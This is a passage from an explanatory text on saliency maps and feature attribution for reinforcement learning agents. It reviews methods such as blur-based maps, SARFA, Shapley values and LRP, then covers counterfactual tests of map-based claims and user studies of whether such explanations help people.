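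The network then processes the same history twice, once with the original latest frame and once with the blurred one. The actor's score for the location is half the squared change in the logits, added up over all actions:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

The symbol $\pi_u$ stands for the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ for the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with only the last one blurred. The critic gets a separate map from the change in its value estimate:

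$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

To save time, Greydanus and colleagues test only every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80 by 80 pixel frames, they run the network once for each of 16 × 16 = 256 locations. They then enlarge both maps and lay them over the game, the actor's in blue and the critic's in red.

A location can have a high actor score without affecting the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot's logits are 2 for "left" and 1 for "right", which gives probabilities of about 73 and 27 per cent. Blurring one spot adds 1 to both logits. The score is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits. Blurring a second spot instead adds 1 only to the logit for "right". This makes the robot equally likely to turn either way, but the score is only ½. The map is therefore twice as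 bright at the first spot, even though only the second affects the choice. Squaring also hides the direction of the effect, as it does in sensitivity analysis.

Using probabilities instead of logits would avoid the first problem. The first spot would then score 0 and the second about 0.05. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps, but sharpness is not evidence that a map is right.

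### Explaining one action rather than all of them

Other methods score only the effect on the action the agent took. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe the object saliency method of Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) as a simple difference between Q-values:

$$S[f] = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action taken, and $s'$ is the state $s$ after a change to feature $f$, such as the removal of a chess piece. Puri and colleagues think this is still not specific enough. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the Q-value of the bishop move because White would be much worse off without it whatever the move. A map based on the change in the whole policy highlights a black pawn whose removal improves a different white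 move but leaves the bishop move's value unchanged.

Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), aims to give both pieces a low score. It first turns the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how far the preference for the chosen action falls:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

It then leaves out the chosen action and calculates preferences among the remaining ones, before and after the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, compares the two. SARFA converts the divergence into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1 and takes the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low:

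$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the robot can also go straight, and its Q-values for left, right and straight are 3, 2 and 2. Removing the light that shows a full battery lowers all three by 2. Removing the room sign lowers only the value of turning left, to 1. Removing a barrier from the corridor on the right raises the value of turning right to 5. If we also treat the three numbers as logits, the scores are as follows.

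| Feature removed | Half the squared change | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery light | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Room sign | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Barrier | 4.5 | 0 | 0.55 |

Only SARFA gives the battery light a score of zero, which is correct, since the light doesn't affect which turn is best. But SARFA hardly reduces the score of the barrier, which mainly affects another action. With two remaining actions that start out equal, the divergence can never exceed 0.69, so $K$ stays above 0.59. Arguably, the barrier doesn't deserve a low score anyway, since it is a good answer if an operator asks why the robot went left rather than right.

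Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved fifteen puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered for the right move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

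The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are right, two of the three kinds of map made people worse at the puzzles.

In a second test, three stronger players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a piece they had marked outscored an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. It stayed at 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unimportant piece from each position. Both tests show that the maps agree with good human play and help people find it. The tests are weaker evidence about how Stockfish chooses a move, because a program can find the same move in a different way from a person.

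Some of the chess maps seem to reveal a plan. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. After the king captures the queen, the rook gives checkmate while the bishop guards the escape square. The highlighted pieces matter because of what happens two moves later, but the map shows only squares and their brightness, so a reader needs to know chess to work out the sequence.

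Puri and colleagues also list limits of their method. It only removes things, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Removing things may also create impossible positions. The method tests each feature alone, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Shapley values take combinations of features into account. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply them to agents and argue that earlier work was often unclear about what it was explaining. They distinguish an agent's behaviour (its choice of action), the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes.

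In the example, a car follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move has a reward of -1 and reaching the destination adds 10, so following the signs gives a total reward of 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction leads to an equally short route, but a right turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

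Suppose the car uses only the direction and turns at random when the direction is hidden. At the first junction, seeing the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for behaviour and the distance gets 0. Both get 0 for the outcome, because the trip is worth 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, a random turn is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4 on average. When the car sees the direction, it makes the turn worth 9, so the direction adds 5. The direction therefore determines the turn at both junctions but affects the reward only at the second.

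The distance could still help someone predict the reward. A passenger who reads "2 miles" can estimate how much of the trip remains, even though the number doesn't affect how the car drives. Similarly, the critic's map in the method of Greydanus and colleagues shows which parts of the frame change the predicted future reward, but not whether the agent would earn less without them.

To calculate these values for a real policy, one has to decide how the agent would act if it knew only some features. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features:

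$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of known features and $s_C$ their values in state $s$. For outcomes, the agent acts on this partial information only in state $s$ and sees all features in every other state. This isolates the effect of the features in $s$.

The averaging can give credit to a feature the policy doesn't use, as it did with the robot's sign and poster. The car visits only two junctions, so "10 miles" identifies the first one as well as "right" does. The formula therefore gives direction and distance 0.25 each for the right turn, even if the car never uses distances. Drawing the missing features independently would give an unused feature zero but would also produce signs that don't exist, such as "left, 10 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because the policy's response to a state that cannot occur is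 hard to interpret.

Exact Shapley values take even more computation here than for a classifier, because explaining outcomes requires a separate estimate of the reward that follows for each subset of features. The group's earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) suggests sampling and estimating the reward from repeated runs of the policy. The later *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same three targets.

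In all this work, "outcome" means the expected total reward. Beechey and colleagues note that it could also mean the next state, but leave that to future work. For the delivery robot, the ramp and the lift lead to the same reward. A feature that makes the robot choose the lift would therefore get an outcome value of zero, even though an operator who knows the lift is broken would want to know about it.

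### What the blur maps showed in games

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* on 40 million frames each, until the agents played well above human level. The researchers then made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted the strategies that stood out.

The *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From ordinary video, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. While the ball approached, little was salient except the agent's own paddle, and after the winning shot only the ball was salient. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the movements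 of the ball and the opponent were fully predictable.

The maps fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The blur affects only the latest frame, so the ball could have a low score because the agent's memory already contained its path. A blurred ball also stays centred on the same point, which may be all the network needs. Playing the agent against a different opponent would test directly for overfitting, but the paper describes no such test.

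Greydanus and colleagues examined the memory separately by shrinking its numbers by 1 per cent and measuring how much the policy changed. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

In *Space Invaders*, they had been unsure whether the agent fired at dense groups of aliens or picked individual targets. In the maps, a single alien became salient first for the actor and then, around the time of the shot, for the critic. They took this to be a sophisticated aiming strategy. Maps of half-trained agents lacked this pattern and highlighted the shield in front of the ship, so these agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming.

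In *Breakout*, strong players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind it and scores quickly. The critic's map was fairly inactive at first, but twenty frames later the far left of the wall became salient and stayed so for 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next, but other researchers later challenged this interpretation with experiments. Even if the observation is right, it concerns the critic, while the actor chooses the agent's actions.

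The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared, but the ghosts they should have avoided were not salient. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. In the racing game *Enduro*, the distant mountains were salient but a nearby car was not. The finding about the ghosts is more secure than the one about *Enduro* because anyone can confirm it from the reward function without trusting the map.

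### Layer-wise relevance propagation on game agents

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to Deep Q-Networks playing *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. They explained the highest Q-value and used the simple rule, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, in all layers but the first. In the first layer, they divided the relevance according to the squared weights, because most of the screen is black and the simple rule would give no relevance to black pixels, which have a value of zero.

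The *Video Pinball* agent scored above human level without using the flippers, the levers meant to keep the ball in play. It controlled the ball only by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a penalty. The flippers never received any relevance. Early in the game, relevance concentrated on the ball, a pipe at the top right, and a row of icons that change each time the ball passes through that pipe. After the fourth pass, which earns an extra ball, relevance moved to a pipe at the top left, where the agent then scored indefinitely. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as a strategy of first securing the extra ball and then collecting points, with the icons used to track progress.

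The videos show the agent nudging the table and changing sides after four passes, which confirms part of this account. The claim about the icons is based on the heatmaps. Hiding the icons and checking whether the agent still changes sides would test that claim.

In *Breakout*, relevance followed the ball and fell on the paddle only briefly, when the ball was about to reach it. Once the agent had dug a tunnel through the wall, a cloud of relevance stayed above the wall, even while the ball was below. Lapuschkin and colleagues believe this clearly shows that the agent's strategy is to get the ball above the bricks and keep it there. But the Q-values of different actions are usually almost equal, so a cloud in a map of the highest Q-value may show only that the agent expects many points in this situation.

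The same agent also got stuck in a situation a beginner could handle. If it lost the ball late in the game while its paddle was at the right edge of the screen, it kept choosing to move right. The picture stopped changing, so the agent made the same choice forever unless a random action restarted the game. The paddle's relevance had dropped to almost nothing when the ball disappeared. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the agent had seen too few situations with an almost empty wall during training.

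### Following relevance through training

To find out when the tunnel became important, Lapuschkin and colleagues saved a *Breakout* network at 200 stages of training and repeated the training six times. They showed all the networks the same frames, taken from a game played by a fully trained agent, and measured each object's relative relevance:

$$r = \frac{R_o / R}{A_o / A}$$

Here $R_o$ is the relevance on the object and $A_o$ is the object's area, while $R$ and $A$ are the totals for the whole frame. A ball that covers 0.5 per cent of the frame and receives 5 per cent of the relevance has a value of 10. The ball's relevance rose first, followed by the paddle's a few stages later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after 40 to 50 stages and levelled off at about stage 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as a shift from controlling the ball to a long-term strategy.

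The shift depended on the network's design and its training data. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two quickly focused on the ball and paddle, but the tunnel never became relevant, and the network returned only three out of four balls. A larger replay memory, the store of past experience that training samples from, delayed the shift to the tunnel but made it more abrupt.

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with gradient maps, which gave the tunnel no relevance at any stage. They prefer LRP for this reason, but the disagreement could also count against LRP. The tunnel consists of empty black pixels, and LRP's squared-weight rule passes relevance to every pixel a first-layer neuron covers, including empty ones. Some of the relevance assigned to the tunnel may therefore belong to the bricks beside it.

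Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed relevance through training for a wider range of agents and added tests of behaviour. By "attention" they mean the share of saliency that falls on an object. They first use LRP to select the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90 per cent of the output's relevance, then trace each neuron's relevance back to the input. The attention to an object $o$ is

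$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is a fixed set of 50 inputs, $S$ is the set of selected neurons, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_o^{(k)}$ is the part of that neuron's relevance map that falls on the object. If two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball receives 0.5 of the first neuron's map and 0.2 of the second's, the ball's attention on that input is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Unlike the relative relevance above, this measure does not correct for size. A large wall of bricks may score higher than a small ball for that reason alone, so it is safer to compare agents than objects.

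Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents per algorithm. In *Breakout*, all the agents first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their play noticeably improved. But DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, ended with about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO, which train an actor and a critic, ended with about 20 per cent. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so game scores alone would not have shown this difference.

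Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their whole score, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is much better evidence than a heatmap alone, because an independent test confirmed the weakness that the maps suggested. They attribute the weakness partly to the replay memory. The attention pattern also appeared with three other saliency methods.

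The algorithms differed consistently in all four games. Separation between their profiles ranged from 0.80 in *Pong* to 0.93 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate). Each value had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

In another experiment, agents controlled a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. When Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, they paid significantly more attention to the buttons. But the new agents also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the first agents, so some of the difference in attention might reflect how little they had learned.

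Beylier and colleagues' custom versions of *Pong* come closest to testing what an agent pursues. One version adds a second ball that earns nothing, and agents in that version attended mainly to the first ball. Another rewards the agent for hitting the second ball with its paddle, and there the agents attended mainly to the second ball. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the colours did not change their preference.

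Agents trained with the worthless second ball still paid it some attention, and in the trials they sometimes went for it. The attention alone could have meant that they were tracking the ball in order to ignore it.

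## Do the explanations drawn from an agent's saliency maps hold up?

Beylier and colleagues could tell how their agents treated the second ball because they also tested which ball the agents went for. Such tests are rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers interpreted the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

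Two of those three concern agents that seemed to have memorised their games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the experimenters put an extra pellet next to the agent's usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. In *Space Invaders*, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the aliens. The third is Rupprecht and colleagues' finding about the submarine that ran out of air. Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about overfitting in *Pong*, aiming in *Space Invaders* and the "tunneling mode" in *Breakout*. None of the eight was tested further.

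Some of the claims are hard to test. One paper claims that a *Seaquest* agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another describes a racing agent whose saliency map shifts from the cars to the countdown when 13 cars remain, and concludes that the agent "celebrates in advance". Atrey and colleagues ask what experiment could show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

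Many saliency maps already come from experiments, but these change only pixels. Blurring the ball in a frame of *Breakout* doesn't change where the ball is in the game. It gives the network a picture that the game would never draw and that training did not prepare it for. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. They prefer to change the game's state, the record of where every object is, and let the game draw the new picture.

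A change of state used to test a claim has to preserve the concept that the claim is about. Suppose the operators claim that their robot turns left wherever it sees the blue poster. They could test this by hanging the poster at other junctions, which changes the view but keeps a poster at a junction. Atrey and colleagues call such a change semantics-preserving. If the operators moved the robot to another floor instead, the route to room 12 would also change, and they couldn't tell which difference had mattered. Causality researchers call this mistake a fat-hand intervention.

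To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the robot, $X$ would be the poster, $R$ a way of detecting it, and $B$ turning left wherever it hangs. If the agent has learned $R$, the saliency of $X$ should stay roughly the same in any new state that preserves the concept.

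They tested three claims of this form on agents they had trained to play *Breakout* and *Amidar*. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers place every object where they like. They made one kind of saliency map from gradients, one from blurring, and one from masking whole objects. They measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

### Moving the tunnel

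The claim about *Breakout* is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If this is right, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should matter too. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways. They expected the bright patch on the saliency map to follow the tunnel and stay about equally bright.

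Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency around the tunnel still did not match the original pattern.

For this agent, the result refutes the general claim that the tunnel was bright because it was a tunnel, since its position also mattered. The result does not rule out the narrower claim that the agent responds to a gap on the side where it nearly always digs. It may have learned to do so there, having seen few gaps elsewhere.

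The result removes the reason for reading a strategy into the original map, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at tunnels. The case study compares maps, not where the agent sent the ball, and the agent might have hit the ball through the relocated tunnel anyway. The result also doesn't show that the maps were wrong, since blurring the tunnel may really have had less effect in the new position. To learn whether the agent aims at tunnels, one would have to put tunnels in many places and count how often the ball goes in.

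Atrey and colleagues also tested a different agent from Greydanus and colleagues, whose agent had a memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the state would not work well on agents with a memory, because of what they can memorise.

### The score and the enemies

In *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the agent has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. This may be because the agent uses the score to choose its moves. The game is deterministic, so a given score tends to go with a given position, and the agent could have learned which move to make at each score.

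Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at the same intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent earned less, by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the original game.

They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For the object-based maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. In the text, they call all but one insignificant, although the full results give very small p-values for three of the four. But even the highest correlation, 0.27, accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation, so the conclusion that the link is weak still holds.

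This case arguably supports the maps more than Atrey and colleagues allow. Altering the score made the agent play worse, so its actions did depend on the score, as the maps had suggested. The maps were a reasonable guide to what information the agent used to choose its actions, but they could not show how it used that information or which scores would get it killed.

The remaining claim is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. Enemies close to the agent had looked brighter to the researchers on the saliency maps. The researchers compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the agent over 1,000 frames, and then moved the enemies closer or further away. They report no correlation between saliency and distance in either case.

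That claim is too strong for the maps made by blurring. In the ordinary game, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32 and very small p-values. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, a significant effect remained for only one of the five, with a correlation of about −0.13. Distance therefore seems to have had little direct influence on salience. Something else that changes during the game, such as the agent's position, may have affected both.

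Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain its behaviour without further tests. The operators of a real robot can't change a building as easily as the state of a game, but they can run simple tests, such as moving a poster to see whether the robot behaves differently.

### Making a network blind to one object

Another way to test an explanation is to change the network instead of the game. If a map suggests that part of the network detects a particular hazard, disabling that part should make the agent run into that hazard and no other. Researchers tried this on an agent that plays *CoinRun*, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly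 discounted for delay.

The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute the value to the activations of a hidden layer rather than to pixels. The baseline had all of the layer's activations set to zero. A positive score means that an activation raises the predicted chance of success.

The layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to some pattern anywhere in the image. The researchers used a standard factorisation method to summarise the attributions in a few combinations of channels. To find out what a combination detects, they looked at the patches of real game frames that activated it most. Some combinations responded to coins, some to saws, and some to enemies moving left.

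This helped explain odd moments in the agent's play. At one point the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The attribution traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background, which activated the coin detector. At another point the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the saw detector responded to the agent's own character crouching against a mottled background.

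The labels might still have been wrong, so the researchers edited the network. Let $v$ be the combination of channels that seems to detect saws. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The product removes whatever lies in the direction of $v$ and keeps the rest. If $v$ were a single channel, this would amount to setting all weights from that channel to zero, and in practice it came close to that. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure.

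| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures caused by saws became about 34 times as common after the first edit, while other failures did not increase. The second edit mainly affected enemies moving left but also had some effect on those moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. A heatmap alone could not have supported such a specific prediction about how the agent would die.

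The edited network could still partly detect saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game, the original network failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit added only about 39 per cent as many failures as making the saws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the attribution missed. An operator who relied on the attribution would have a correct but incomplete list of what the agent uses.

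### Why the training levels may matter

The same researchers suspected that they could label the channels only because *CoinRun* is so varied. They proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. In *CoinRun*, the arrangement of objects varies at random from level to level, and the interpretable channels detected objects. An agent can memorise the same few levels, but to cope with new arrangements it needs a general way of recognising a saw.

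To test this, the researchers trained networks on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two of the researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had been trained on.

| Training levels | New levels completed (two networks) | Features judged interpretable (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% and 64% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 75% and 73% | 14% |
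| 10,000 | 98% and 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% and 99% | 84% |

When trained on 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. The judgements were subjective and varied a lot. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

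The hypothesis would still fit the results of Atrey and colleagues. *Breakout* starts with the same wall every time, so an agent may never need a concept of a tunnel that works anywhere on the screen. Our delivery robot has learned in a single building, where the sign and the poster always hang together. If the hypothesis is right, a map of its network might show features that match neither "sign" nor "poster".

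### Saliency maps for a learned reward

For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward function, so designers train a separate network on examples of human behaviour or human judgements to predict reward, then use its output to train the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examine these reward networks instead of policies. They expect objectives to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend heading to the airport will arrive there without being able to predict which turns the friend will take.

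Michaud and colleagues began with a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. Correct prediction should require both images, because once the agent covers the block, only the first image shows it. But the gradient was large only for the second image. They guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever the second image showed no goal block.

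Tests on handmade images confirmed the hypothesis that the saliency map had suggested. When the block was removed, the network gave a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When a second block was added and the agent reached one of the two, the reward was about 0. With many blocks, it was strongly negative.

Policies trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goal blocks still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. In the new grid, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a block earned the most reward.

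More generally, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling all rewards changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does adding a term of the form

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 in one corridor and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot gains 4.5 when it enters the corridor and loses 5 when it leaves one move later. Discounted by one step, the loss is also 4.5, so the detour through the corridor has brought it nothing. A saliency map of the new reward function would still highlight whatever shows that the robot is in that corridor. Conversely, a small change that swaps the rewards of the best and second-best states can alter the policy completely.

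The same problem arose in Atari games. In *Seaquest*, the displayed score was the most salient region for the learned reward function, which could detect when the digits changed. In *Breakout*, the ball was most salient, because the score changes one step too late to be useful. Hiding the score in *Seaquest* made the predicted reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 for one trained with the score visible. Hiding the score also hurt policies trained on the true reward, whose return fell from 1,746 to 934. The damage was therefore much smaller than one would expect from the maps.

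Michaud and colleagues describe their methods as conservative because the methods detect major faults but also many differences that don't matter. The learned reward could still fail badly elsewhere. For example, if some object in the grid deleted the goal blocks, the network would reward the agent for reaching that object. Even a perfect understanding of a reward function would not reveal the policy's goal, as the example of the robot with the charging dock shows.

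### Choosing the better agent

An accurate explanation can also be useless to its readers. User studies have therefore tested whether saliency maps help people choose between agents, predict an agent's next action, or describe its strategy, with differing results.

Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to imitate an expert, and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. For control agents, these pixels were random. Both kinds of agent reached human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. But their saliency maps differed clearly, and showed that the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels. Those agents would presumably play badly without them.

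The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout*, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7 per cent also identified the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information. Participants generally said they changed their minds after seeing it attend to "the green dots". Every participant saw the maps after the plain videos, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for part of the change. The flaw was also unusually easy to see, because the hint pixels were in a fixed place on the screen where nothing else happened. Even so, about four in ten participants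 did not pick the right agent.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) used a harder comparison, between three *Pac-Man* agents trained with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched short video summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of appropriate trust, since the better choice is the agent that scored more.

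Some summaries showed randomly sampled moments of play. Others showed important moments, when the Q-values of different actions were far apart, so the choice of action mattered. Half the participants in each group also saw LRP maps laid over the video. The selection of moments had more effect than the maps. Without maps, people who saw important moments chose significantly better than those who saw random ones. Adding maps to random moments seemed to help, but the effect was not significant. Adding them to important moments brought no further improvement.

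### Predicting the next action

An operator who understands a robot should be able to predict what it will do next. Prediction is a stricter test than choosing between two agents, and saliency maps have done worse on it. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues report that the object saliency maps they developed and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what a *Pac-Man* agent would do.

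Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger study with 124 students who had no training in AI. In a simple strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four regions of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps as an explanation. Another saw "reward bars", which split the predicted future score for each action into parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

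No group's predictions improved over the session. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the control group were right without any help. At others, where the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At three points, the control group did best and the group that saw both explanations did worst. Some people in that group tried to account for everything they had seen, while people in the control group applied simple rules, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. The group that saw both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

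Results for image classifiers are similar, although classifiers are simpler to predict because their outputs don't depend on a plan. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that LRP maps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images. According to Huber and colleagues, people who saw the maps still predicted correctly in only about 60 per cent of cases.

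### Describing what the agent is doing

Maps look somewhat better when people only have to describe an agent's strategy. Huber and colleagues asked participants to name up to three objects that mattered most to each *Pac-Man* agent and to describe its strategy in writing. Summaries of important moments significantly improved the choice of objects, but the maps did not. The written descriptions were best when people saw both, though this was only a trend. Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers. One wondered whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area, which could not be determined from the map.

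People learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. The maps helped them identify the evidence for the agent's actions. For example, they saw that the agent relied heavily on the position of its own character, which they had otherwise thought important without recognising it as a source of information. The summaries, which showed what the agent did in well-chosen situations, were more useful for identifying its goals, such as eating power pills. Huber and colleagues therefore connect maps with attention and summaries with intentions.

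The two user studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) measure understanding of goals more directly. Participants rank the parts of the reward by how much priority the agent gives them.

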